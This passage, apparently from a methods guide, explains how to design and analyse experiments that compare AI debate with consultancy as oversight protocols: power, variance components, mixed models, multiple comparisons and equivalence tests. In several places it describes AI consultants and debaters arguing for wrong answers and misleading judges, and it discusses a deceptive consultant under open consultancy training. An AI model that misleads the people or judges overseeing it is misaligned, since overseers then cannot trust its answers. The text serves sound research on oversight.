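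A simpler calculation gives a useful lower limit. Michael and colleagues found accuracies of 84% in human debate and 74% in human consultancy. If every verdict were independent, the number needed per protocol to detect such a difference with 80% power would be

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.10² ≈ 256.

With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the experiment would detect a true 10-point difference only about 46% of the time, even if the verdicts were independent. Clustering by judge and debater lowers that chance further. Detecting 10 points requires a standard error of about 3.6 points, but in the invented example, variation among the five judges and four debaters alone produces a standard error of 4.8 points, so no number of verdicts from them would be enough.

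Assuming that the true difference is 10 points because an earlier experiment found 10 is also risky. Brysbaert and Stevens advise against planning from published effects, which tend to be exaggerated. This is because significant results are more likely to be published, and small experiments reach significance only when the estimate is large. If the true accuracies were 84% and 79%, the experiment would need about 940 independent verdicts per protocol.

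Standard power calculators can make a sample seem large enough when it isn't. Carro and colleagues planned their human experiment with G*Power, which treats participants as the only random factor and so ignores variation between topics and between debaters. For five conditions and two kinds of prior belief, the calculation gave a minimum of 200 people, or 20 in each of the ten groups, to detect a "medium" interaction between condition and belief with 80% power. But when accuracy is near 50%, an effect of that size corresponds to a 25-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two protocols.

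Carro and colleagues eventually recruited 507 people, about 100 per condition. With 100 independent verdicts under each of two protocols and accuracy near 50%, the minimum detectable difference is still about 20 points. When they compared two versions of debate, accuracy differed by only 0.8 points, but the 95% interval ran from −15.0 to +13.3. Their main finding is more precise because it compares each judge's answers before and after the debate, so each person serves as their own control.

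### Why adding questions stops helping

In an experiment with one random factor, power approaches 100% as the sample grows. Westfall, Kenny and Judd showed in 2014 that with two crossed random factors, if the sample of only one factor grows, power approaches a maximum that may be far below 100%.

Judd and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which participants respond to stimuli under two conditions, with each stimulus appearing in only one. The true effect is half a standard deviation. With eight stimuli that account for 30% of the variance, their formula gives a maximum power of about 20%, however many people take part. With 32 stimuli, the maximum is about 70%.

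The same limit applies to the invented debate experiment. If debate is truly 10 points better, the design with 100 questions, five judges and four debaters has about 38% power. Adding any number of questions would raise this to at most 41%. Doubling the judges to ten and the debaters to eight, with the same 100 questions, would raise power to about 72%.

Judd and colleagues derive several rules of thumb from their formulas. Enlarging the sample with the larger variance components usually helps most. When the components are similar, enlarging the smaller sample helps most. For example, going from 10 judges to 20 helps far more than going from 300 questions to 310. If only one factor can occur under both protocols, it should generally be the one with the larger components, because its main effect will then cancel.

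Their most surprising rule applies when each person can give only a limited number of responses. If 30 judges give 15 verdicts each, the least powerful design is to have them all judge the same 15 questions. Giving each judge a different set raises the number of questions to 450 with no extra judging. But this is expensive in a debate experiment, because each new question needs an answer key and new transcripts. The small repeated experiments described earlier are a compromise. Three groups of ten judges, each with its own 15 questions, would cover 45 questions.

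Adding protocols also lowers power. When Brysbaert and Stevens simulated a word-recognition experiment with 40 participants and 78 words, adding a third condition midway between the other two lowered power from 80% to 75%. Increasing the number of words to 117, which kept 39 words per condition, raised power to 83%. An experimenter who adds a judge-alone condition to debate and consultancy should therefore also add questions or judges.

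### 350,000 judgments of AI systems

The most extensive design projection for AI judges comes from Anand, who analysed 350,000 judgments of answers from 42 AI systems (14 models, each with three different prompts). Nine AI judges scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, using tasks from four sets, including MT-Bench. The error formula has the same structure as the one for protocols, with AI systems in their place.

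As mentioned earlier, using a single judge puts an upper limit on the generalizability coefficient, however many tasks there are. For ranking the systems, the limit is

σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system and judge)].

On MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.60 for judges like the nine in the full panel and 0.798 for judges like the six current models in that panel. Both are below the conventional target of 0.8. With 30 tasks and three scores per answer, reaching 0.8 would take 25 judges like those in the full panel, or five like the current models.

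Anand recommends adding judges before adding tasks, but the figure of 25 judges depends heavily on the limit of 30 tasks. Some systems are better at particular tasks, and with only 30 tasks, this interaction alone accounts for nearly 90% of the error that a coefficient of 0.8 allows. That leaves little room for judge error, so the panel needs many judges. If we put Anand's variance components into the formula with 80 tasks, the full length of MT-Bench, the requirement falls to about five judges. A single judge would still be too few, however many tasks were added.

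Anand's calculations also support using more tasks and more judges as the number of judge calls grows. On MT-Bench, the best design was 30 tasks and four judges for 120 calls per system, and 108 tasks and ten judges for 1,080 calls. Scoring each answer once was best for every number of calls, because repeating a score uses a call that could cover a new task or judge.

With one judge and 30 tasks, the minimum detectable difference between two systems ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points across the four task sets. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to the same scale. All 17 were smaller than 0.54 points, the minimum detectable difference for the full benchmark. These minimums are 1.96 standard errors, which makes no allowance for power. A difference would have to be about 43% larger to be detected with 80% power.

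The way judges gave their verdicts mattered more than the number of judges. Using MT-Bench's own instructions, which include a ten-point scale and reference answers for some tasks, reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to three on matched data. In another test, four judges compared each system's answer with one from GPT-4o mini and chose the better one, and the ceiling for a single judge rose to 0.986. This estimate comes from only 11 systems, but the lower end of its interval, 0.934, is still well above the ceilings for individual scores.

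In pairwise comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates was 7.0 points, so always putting the new system first could produce a typical published improvement from position alone. Showing every pair in both orders would remove this bias. Subtracting a constant would not, because the size of the bias varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

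Two technical faults could have distorted the projection. Stored responses made the judges look perfectly consistent, as described earlier, which would have made repeated scores seem useless. Some judges also returned empty responses because their output limit left no room for an answer after their reasoning, so they were missing from the data but still counted in the planned design. An experimenter who projects the error for nine judges should check that all nine gave verdicts.

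These numbers do not transfer directly to a debate experiment. Anand's benchmark uses judges to measure the systems, so a large interaction means that judges disagree about which system is better. In a debate experiment, the judge is part of what is being tested, and an interaction between protocol and judge means that debate helps some judges reach the *correct answer* more than others. This interaction can be large even if the judges agree completely about which debater argued better. Anand's data had no answer key, so they cannot show how large it is.

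Anand's high ceiling for pairwise verdicts describes how well a judge can distinguish 11 systems of very different quality. It does not carry over to debate protocols, even though a debate judge also chooses between two answers. Two protocols may differ by only a few points, and the standard error is more useful than a coefficient for comparing them. A second debate on the same question may also go differently, and Anand's design did not separate this source of error. The same formulas apply, but the variance components must be estimated from a pilot with debates.

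### From pilot to budget

The experiment should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that would change a decision. If debate costs twice as much as consultancy and a team would adopt it only for a gain of at least 10 points, the experiment should be able to detect a 10-point gain, even if published effects are larger.

The pilot data then provide estimates of the variance components, which are the numerators in the error formula. The pilot should use the same instructions, kinds of questions and judge population as the main experiment. Messing treats projections for AI judges as a diagnostic tool, not a mechanical rule, because they depend on the pilot's judges and prompts. Each pilot judge should work under both protocols, and some questions should have several transcripts.

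The next step is to calculate the minimum detectable difference for different numbers of judges and questions, and choose the cheapest design that makes it small enough. *Alternative solutions for optimization problems in generalizability theory* (Sanders, 1991) shows how to use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to find the best number of levels for each factor within a budget. In the simplest case, where each judge and each question adds a fixed cost, the best number of each is proportional to the square root of the ratio of its error contribution to its cost. For example, if judges contribute four times as much error as questions at the same cost, the design should have twice as many judges as questions.

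Formulas are convenient for narrowing the choice, but simulation is safer for the final design. The analyst generates hundreds of artificial experiments from the pilot model, analyses each one as planned, and counts how many give a significant result. Brysbaert and Stevens found the formula from Westfall and colleagues too optimistic for reaction times. With 40 participants, the formula gives about 96 words for 80% power, but samples from a very large real dataset reached only 70% power with 100 words. They recommend the R package simr, which simulates experiments from a fitted mixed model. FORRT's teaching-resource entry *PANGEA* describes a web program for designs with any number of fixed or random factors, which is useful when questions, judges and debaters all vary.

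Suppose we are budgeting for a study with human judges in which one AI model supplies all the arguments, so the debater is fixed. We want to detect a 10-point difference that applies to new judges and questions. People cannot judge the same question twice, so the interaction between question and judge no longer cancels. If the variance of that interaction is 0.015, the residual variance rises from 0.12 to 0.135.

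The experimenters also have to decide how many verdicts to request from each person. Khan and colleagues obtained about 45. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, participants completed 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates on average. Suppose each judge gives 20 verdicts, ten per protocol. Each judge then contributes 0.002 + 0.135 / 10, or 0.0155, to the error, and each question contributes 0.010. The variance of the difference is

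2 × (0.0155 / *j* + 0.010 / *q*).

If a judge costs $70 to recruit, train and pay, and a question costs $30 to check and turn into transcripts, the best ratio is √[(0.010 / 30) / (0.0155 / 70)], or about 1.2 questions per judge. With 37 judges and 46 questions, the total cost is $3,970, the standard error is 3.6 points and the minimum detectable difference is about 10 points. Using 30 judges and 100 questions would be about as precise but would cost $5,100.

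Detecting a 5-point effect would take four times as many judges and questions, and so cost four times as much. If that is too expensive, it is better to know before running the experiment than to publish an inconclusive result.

The pilot's estimates may be far from the truth. If the 0.002 estimate came from five judges, its 95% interval would run from about 0.0007 to 0.0165 even without noise in their verdicts. With 46 questions, the required number of judges would then range from 34 to 72. *Confidence Bounds and Power for the Reliability of Observational Measures* (2015), which covers studies of classroom quality, simulates intervals for the later study that include the uncertainty in the pilot's variance components. Debate experimenters can similarly draw many plausible sets of components and choose a design with enough power for most of them.

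*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a study of when people change their minds to agree with an AI, used simulation to choose its number of participants. The study fitted a logistic mixed model to a pilot of 57 people and simulated experiments with 100 to 500 participants. Power exceeded 80% with 300. The study registered its plan in advance and recruited 320 people to allow for exclusions, which left 304. Each participant received $5.60 plus a $1.60 bonus for accuracy, so base payments for all 320 came to $1,792.

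*A budget for AI judges.* Verdicts from AI judges cost little, and the same judge can assess every question under both protocols. The number of judges, questions and debaters therefore depends mostly on how broadly the claim is meant to apply.

A team that has already chosen one judge and one debater can treat both as fixed. With one transcript per question in each protocol and one verdict per transcript, the error per question is 0.010 + 0.12 = 0.13, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 820 questions. If 0.05 of that error comes from the judge's inconsistency on the same transcript, averaging three verdicts reduces the requirement to about 610 questions. When a transcript costs ten times as much as a verdict, this lowers the total cost by 12%. Averaging ten verdicts would reduce the requirement to about 530 questions but raise the total cost by 19% compared with using one verdict.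 Anand found no benefit from repeated scores because the calculation included only the cost of judging.

A claim about AI judges in general requires a much larger experiment. With the debater still fixed, detecting a 5-point difference takes at least 15 judges, even with unlimited questions. If the claim also covers new debaters, one adequate design has 40 judges, 40 debaters, 500 questions and about 8,400 verdicts per protocol. CyclicJudge's method of rotating judges can spread the verdicts evenly.

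Few researchers could find 40 suitable debater models that are not closely related, so it is usually more practical to fix two or three debaters, name them in the claim, and spend the money on questions and judges. The pilot matters more with AI judges than with human ones. A person's 20 verdicts are so noisy that the interaction between protocol and judge is a small part of the error, but an AI judge that gives thousands of verdicts has little noise left. The required number of AI judges is therefore almost proportional to the estimated interaction, which a pilot with five judges could easily get wrong by a factor of several. A pilot's budget is better spent on ten or more judges and a modest set of questions than on two judges and a thousand questions.

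## Testing whether one protocol beats another

The right test for comparing two protocols depends on what the claim covers. If an AI judge answers 80% of questions correctly in debate and 75% in consultancy, the difference may be good evidence that debate helps this judge with this debater, even if it is poor evidence that debate helps judges in general.

| The claim covers | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|
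| One judge and one debater, on new questions | A paired test over questions, or a bootstrap that resamples questions |
| New judges and new questions | A bootstrap that resamples both, or a mixed model in which the protocol effect varies by judge and question |
| New debaters as well | A mixed model in which the protocol effect also varies by debater |

### Paired tests over questions

Suppose the judge saw the same 500 questions under both protocols. Both verdicts were right on 330 questions and both were wrong on 55. Only the debate verdict was right on 70, and only the consultancy verdict on 45. McNemar's test compares 70 with 45 and leaves out the 385 questions on which the protocols did equally well. If the protocols were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.02). Treating the verdicts as two unrelated groups of 500 would give p = 0.06, because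 differences in question difficulty would add noise to the comparison.

When a question has several verdicts under each protocol, the analyst should average the verdicts within each protocol, subtract one average from the other, and run a t-test on the 500 differences, one per question. The same method works whether the verdicts come from repeated judgments, from consultancies with an honest and a dishonest consultant, or from a panel of judges. With a panel, the result generalizes to new questions judged by the same panel.

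Counting each verdict separately can make a result look stronger than it is. When GPT-5.2 judged debates for Carro and colleagues, it corrected 13 wrong answers and abandoned two right ones in 198 judgments. McNemar's test gives p = 0.007 for 13 against 2. But the 198 judgments came from about 99 debates, each shown in two orders. If the same debates changed the verdict in both orders, counting by debate would give a split of about 7 against 1, and p would be 0.07. Carro and colleagues treat the judgments as independent because correctness was almost uncorrelated within topics. If that is also true of the two orders of a single debate, p = 0.007 is the appropriate value.

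### Resampling questions, then judges as well

Some outcome measures can't be calculated for a single question. Elasky and colleagues had judges decide whether a proposed answer was correct, and scored them with *macro-F1*. The F1 score for correct answers is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that were right and the share of correct answers that the judge recognised. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for incorrect answers. If 70% of proposed answers are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%.

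To compare protocols, Elasky and colleagues resampled the questions with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the difference in macro-F1 each time. They scored both protocols on the same resampled questions, which kept the comparison paired. The judge and debater never changed, so the intervals apply only to that pair of models.

Extending the claim to other judges requires resampling the judges too, keeping each judge's debate and consultancy verdicts together. With few judges, the resulting interval is unreliable. Suppose five judges gain 12, 9, 5, 2 and −3 points from debate, an average of 5. Resampling the judges gives an interval of roughly 0 to 10 points. A t-test on the five gains gives a wider interval, −2 to 12, because it accounts for the uncertainty in estimating a population's spread from five judges. That interval covers only new judges on the same questions, and one that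 also covered new questions would be wider.

### Letting the protocol effect vary

A mixed model can account for differences among judges, questions and debaters at once, but only if its formula includes the right terms. The term `(1 | judge)`, called a random intercept, lets judges differ in general skill but assumes debate helps them all equally. The term `(protocol | judge)` adds a random slope, which lets the benefit of debate vary between judges.

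Leaving out the slopes can produce many false positives. The table below uses the previous section's invented example, with 100 questions, five judges and four debaters, but assumes that debate is truly no better than consultancy on average, so the test should give a significant result 5% of the time.

| The protocol effect varies by | Standard error in the analysis | False positives |
|---|---|---|
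| Question, judge and debater | 5.1 points | 5% |
| Question and debater | 4.3 points | 10% |
| Question and judge | 3.4 points | 20% |
| Question only | 1.8 points | 49% |
| Nothing | 1.2 points | 66% |

These figures apply when the analyst knows the variance components and the claim covers new judges and debaters. Using 1,000 questions would raise the last figure to 88%, because the calculated standard error would shrink while the real error would barely change. If the claim covers only these five judges and four debaters, the fourth row shows the correct analysis.

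Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) argued in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* that researchers should use "maximal" models, which include every random effect the design justifies. They simulated experiments with different numbers of items, with and without a true effect. Maximal models performed well on both false positives and power, according to *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models*.

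The same principle applies to interactions. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether debate helps human judges more than AI judges, and each judge works under both protocols. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, explains that the original guideline was inadequate for many such designs. The model needs a protocol effect that varies by judge, because otherwise a few judges who happen to benefit from debate can look like a difference between human and AI judges.

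Maximal models are hard to fit to small datasets. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) calculates that a maximal model with three experimental factors can require 90 parameters, and reports that the software often fails to find a solution even for small models. Debate experiments can have this problem too, because the number of parameters grows quickly with the number of protocols. `(protocol | judge)` needs three parameters for two protocols and 15 for five, and the corresponding terms for questions and debaters each need the same number.

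In *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) replied to Barr and colleagues that such failures usually mean the model is too complex for the data. In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) added that maximal models can lose power, and recommended choosing a structure that the data support. For example, suppose debate helps all five judges equally, and a test that assumes this would have 80% power. A test based on the variation among the five judges' gains would have only about 56%.

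Using the data to decide whether the model should let the protocol effect vary by judge is risky when there are only five judges. A test for this variation will often miss differences large enough to matter, and the analyst will then drop the judge slope, the term that protects against false positives. The choice should therefore depend on the claim being made. If the claim covers new judges, the model has to let the protocol effect vary by judge. If that model cannot be fitted, the analyst can remove the correlations between random effects and then the less important terms. If the judge slope still cannot be estimated, it is better to treat the judges as fixed and limit the claim to them than to delete the slope and keep the broader claim.

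Analysts should write down the order in which they will remove random effects before they see the results. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infants run in many laboratories, for example, began with a nearly maximal model and removed random effects, starting with the theoretically less important ones, until the model converged.

Published oversight experiments often use simpler models. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of AI help for people checking facts, plus a group without help. Its main model had a random intercept for each participant and no term for the sentences they checked. The model could not include participant slopes, because each person worked in only one condition. But every condition used the same sentences, so it could have included sentence slopes, which let the effect of each kind of help vary by sentence. Leaving out the sentences'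 general difficulty tends to make such a test too cautious, while leaving out the sentence slopes makes it too lenient. Only a new analysis of the individual ratings would show which error is larger.

### Five pairings and their average

The table gives debate's advantage, in points of macro-F1, for each of Elasky and colleagues' five pairings.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy | 95% interval |
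|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

The average difference is 9.0 points. For these five pairings, the 95% interval is about 6 to 12 points if their errors are independent, which is only roughly true because pairings on the same task shared questions. Elasky and colleagues do not claim that the pairings represent a population, but readers may want to know what to expect from other models. If we treat the pairings as a random sample, the five differences have a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so their average has a standard error of 7.7 / √5 = 3.4 points and a 95% interval from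 −0.6 to 18.5. The difference for a sixth pairing could plausibly be anywhere from −14 to +32 points.

This second calculation is only a rough guide. The pairings are not a random sample, there are only two kinds of task, and the differences form two clusters, so the average describes neither cluster well. The differences also depend on the judge's instructions. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judges in two pairings a simpler prompt, the first difference in the table fell to 7.3 points and the gpt-oss difference changed to −1.6. Using these figures lowers the average to 7.0.

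The data are better used to investigate why the pairings differ. Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic outperforms the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges became less careful when a critic was present. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked the answer itself 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate.

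The explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to test it well. There are ten ways to choose three pairings out of five, so an irrelevant measurement would have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. Elasky and colleagues also considered other measurements, such as the judge's own ability, that did not predict the split. Trying several measurements raises the chance that one fits by luck.

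The table pairs each judge with only one debater. To change the judge but keep the debater, Elasky and colleagues also gave the transcripts from the first pairing to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B. They tried both prompts with each judge.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
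| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

(Some differences do not match the rounded scores exactly.)

The debaters' arguments were the same in every row, so the fall in debate's advantage from 14.0 to 3.3 points comes from the judge. Scores in debate hardly changed, but the stronger judge did much better in consultancy, which left less for the critic to add. This fits the proposed explanation and is better evidence for it than the comparison of five pairings, because only the judge changed. It also shows that the interaction between protocol and judge can be large, since replacing one judge with another from the same family removed three-quarters of debate's advantage.

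### A gain in one group and none in the other

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people across five conditions and kept 507 of their responses. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant gain, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Each test compares accuracy before and after a single protocol, so neither shows whether debate beat consultancy.

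Results in the same paper show how this reasoning fails. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged without an assigned belief, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% in consultancy (p = 0.041) and from 85.3% to 78.9% in debate (p = 0.068). The falls are almost the same size, 7.8 and 6.3 points, but only the first is significant, so someone who compared the p-values would conclude that only consultancy misled the judge. A direct comparison of accuracy after debate and after consultancy, reported in the appendix, found no significant difference (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests).

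That test is for an AI judge. Carro and colleagues don't publish a direct comparison of debate and consultancy for human judges, but their percentages let us calculate how many people changed their answers.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 | 41 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right after | 53 | 39 |

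From these counts we can calculate three versions of the difference between protocols, treating participants as independent.

| Comparison | Debate's advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 8.9 points | −6 to 24 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for the first answer | 12.2 points | −1 to 26 |
| Change in accuracy | 18.8 points | 2 to 36 |

The estimates differ because the debate group began 10 points lower. Comparing final accuracy ignores this gap, while comparing changes in accuracy assumes that all of it would have lasted, although people who are guessing may well guess differently the second time. The middle row compares the protocols separately among people whose first answer was right and people whose first answer was wrong, then averages the two results. This is usually the best method if the experimenters choose it before seeing the data. Here it suggests, but does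 not establish, that debate is better.

The counts also show that debate's advantage over consultancy came from misleading fewer people rather than correcting more mistakes. Among people who began with the right answer, 89% kept it after a debate and only 56% after a consultancy. Among those who began with the wrong answer, 35% switched to the right one after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. This pattern would make sense if some people simply believe the consultant, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. We found it by looking through the data, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

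### When the sign of the effect depends on the judge

The results for AI judges in the same study show that a single average can hide important differences. The table gives accuracy before and after debate for judges without an assigned belief.

| Judge | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
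| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are significant after correction, and they have opposite signs. Treating the eight models as a sample of AI judges gives an average change of −5.7 points, with an interval from −14 to +2. For a team that plans to use one of these models, the relevant result is that model's row, not the average. These are changes over a debate, so they do not show whether debate beats consultancy. Carro and colleagues tested that comparison with only one AI judge.

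In another experiment, that judge, Claude Sonnet 4, received instructions to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic.

| Assigned belief | After debate | After consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 93.4% | 75.0% | +18.4 |
| False | 8.1% | 21.0% | −12.9 |
| Average | 50.8% | 48.0% | +2.8 |

The average difference is close to zero because two large effects nearly cancel. Debate pushed the judge further towards its assigned belief, while consultancy pulled it towards whatever the consultant said. Using a model with no interaction between protocol and belief would make the choice of protocol seem hardly to matter.

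Carro and colleagues also compared panels of three and seven AI judges. With the larger panel, final accuracy went from 53.8% to 56.3% under simple voting and from 55.3% to 62.1% when more confident judges had more weight. It went from 50.0% to 48.1% when copies of the same model discussed the debate first, and from 63.1% to 64.3% when the panel mixed different models. None of these differences is significant after correction.

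The design left larger panels little room to outperform smaller ones. The experimenters gave every judge a true or false belief, and set the majorities at two to one or four to three. Half the panels began with a majority instructed to believe something false. In non-diverse panels, a simple vote mostly reproduced the initial majority's belief, whatever the panel's size. The results provide little evidence about whether seven judges with ordinary, partly independent errors would do better than three.

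### Correcting for many comparisons

If 30 independent tests each have a 5% false-positive rate and no effect is real, there is a 79% chance that at least one will be significant. Experiments with several protocols, judges and prompts easily reach 30 tests, and Elasky and colleagues report about that many comparisons.

The Holm method controls the chance of any false positive. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, with five tests, compares the first with 0.05 / 5, the second with 0.05 / 4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Two of the five pairings have p-values below 0.001, and the other three have 0.003, 0.23 and 0.93. The third p-value, 0.003, is below its threshold of 0.05 / 3 = 0.017, but the fourth, 0.23, is above its threshold of 0.05 / 2 = 0.025. Debate's advantage therefore remains significant in three pairings after the correction.

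Whether a result is significant depends on which tests are corrected together. Elasky and colleagues divided their comparisons into separate families and did not correct across them. The Bonferroni correction, which is stricter, would divide 0.05 by all 30 tests, giving a threshold of 0.0017 that the Claude Opus pairing would not meet. Their choice is reasonable, since the five main comparisons address one question and most of the others are checks on it. A family should contain the tests that could each have supported the same main claim.

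In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people without help were right 67.3% of the time on sentences where the AI had low confidence. Showing them search results and selected evidence raised this to 73.3% (p = 0.023). This was the best of nine kinds of help, so the Holm method would require a p-value below 0.05 / 9, or 0.0056, and the result does not meet that threshold. In the debate condition, which showed one AI analysis for each side, accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly lower than without help. In a later round with more practised participants, search results and evidence made no significant difference. The original result may have been partly luck, or, as Jain and colleagues suggest, skilled people may need less help.

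A claim that requires every test to succeed needs no correction for multiple comparisons. For example, the claim that debate helps with *each* of three judges requires all three results to be significant at the 5% level, and extra tests make this harder. Correction is needed when one success is enough to support the claim, such as "debate helps with at least one judge".

The simplest remedy is to name one main comparison before collecting data, such as the average difference between debate and consultancy over the whole panel. The other comparisons can then appear with their intervals as exploratory results.

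### Showing that two protocols are equally good

A non-significant result may mean that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to find one. In the panel-size comparison above, seven judges using confidence-weighted voting were 6.8 points more accurate than three. The p-value was 0.018 before correction and 0.24 after. The correction is a good reason not to claim an improvement, but it does not support the paper's heading that larger panels do not improve accuracy.

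Showing that two protocols are equally good requires an *equivalence test*. The experimenters first choose the largest difference that would not matter in practice, such as 5 points. They can then claim equivalence at the 5% level if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at 5%.)

Elasky and colleagues' two unsuccessful pairings pass this test. The 90% intervals are about −0.6 to 3.4 points for gpt-oss and −3.0 to 2.6 for the smaller Qwen models. With a limit of 3 points, the gpt-oss pairing would fail. Elasky and colleagues claim only that the results show no gain larger than about 3 to 5 points.

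By contrast, Carro and colleagues' two versions of debate would fail the test. Their accuracy was nearly equal, but the interval for the difference was very wide. One version asked people about the subject of the debate, and the other asked about a related subject. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to the related subject, but the interval is wide enough that the benefit could also largely disappear.

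Showing that two protocols are equivalent to within some margin takes slightly more data than detecting a difference of that size. In the earlier example with one fixed AI judge and one fixed debater, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power took about 820 questions. Showing that two equally good protocols differ by less than 5 points, with the same power, takes about 890.

### What to report

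Readers can recompute the error for a different claim only if they have the right information. The most useful thing to publish is a table with one row per verdict, containing:

- the protocol, the question and its source, such as the story or topic;
- the judge and each debater, including model versions, prompts and temperature;
- which side each debater defended and the order in which the judge saw them;
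- a unique transcript label and the number of the repeat;
- the verdict, the probability where available, and the correct answer;
- the date, and the reason for any missing or excluded verdict.

With this table, someone who wants to generalise to new judges can refit the model even if the original analysis treated the judges as fixed. Elasky and colleagues come close to this standard by releasing stored outputs for each round, the prompts, and the scripts that rebuild their tables.

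When privacy or licensing prevents this, the paper should report each judge's result under each protocol, with the number of questions and the standard error of the difference. Separate standard errors for debate and consultancy are not enough, because the standard error of a paired difference also depends on how often the two verdicts agree. We could calculate an interval for the change in Carro and colleagues' human experiment only because they reported how many people switched in each direction, not just the accuracies before and after.

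The paper should also give the exact model formula, the coding of the protocols, every variance component with an interval, and any terms the analysts removed. It should state how many comparisons they made and which one they chose in advance.

Researchers should state the scope of their headline result. For the example at the start of this section, they could write: "With this judge and debater, the judge's accuracy was 5.0 percentage points higher under debate than under consultancy (95% interval 0.8 to 9.2, paired over 500 questions). The interval does not account for variation across judges or debaters."

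## Ruling out other explanations for a difference between protocols

A narrow interval shows that a difference between protocols is probably real, but not what caused it. Debate differs from consultancy in several ways. The judge hears a case for both answers, usually sees more evidence, and no longer has to decide whether to trust a single speaker. Any of these could raise accuracy even if neither debater exposed a lie. Adding judges and questions would only make the estimate of the combined effect more precise, so the experimenters need further conditions that change one thing at a time.

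### A consultant who has to be wrong half the time

Most experiments make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating this baseline shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes letting the consultant choose its answer and training it to be as convincing as possible. Suppose the best case for the correct answer makes the judge 90% sure of it, and the best case for the wrong answer makes the judge 70% sure. If the consultant is assigned each answer half the time, the judge believes it either way and is right 50% of the time. A consultant that can choose gets more reward for defending the correct answer, so training should lead even a deceptive one to do so.

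The argument depends on the truth being more convincing. If the two figures were reversed, the trained consultant would always choose the wrong answer, and accuracy would fall to zero. One commenter on Roger's post sees no reason to expect the truth to win when the judge knows much less than the consultant. An expert can write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who reads only one may accept it, but in a debate the judge can compare them.

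Another commenter, who had run debate experiments, defended assigning answers as a way to measure protocols rather than as a practical method. Assigning answers removes the accuracy that a judge can gain just by trusting a strong model that chooses its own answer. The commenter added that the fair comparison for open consultancy is open debate, in which the first debater also chooses its answer.

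An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the judge always agrees with a consultant, but in debate accepts 90% of the first debater's correct answers and rejects 50% of the wrong ones.

| How the first speaker gets its answer | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned, half of them wrong | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Chosen, 84% of them right | 84% | 84% | 0 points |

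The judge behaves the same way in both rows. Debate lets the judge catch half of the wrong answers, but few of the chosen answers are wrong, and rejecting some of the correct ones cancels the gain.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. In open consultancy, AI judges were about equally convinced by consultants who had chosen the right answer and those who had chosen the wrong one. In open debate, judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the first debater was right, and much better when it was wrong. On reading tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy, because the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time.

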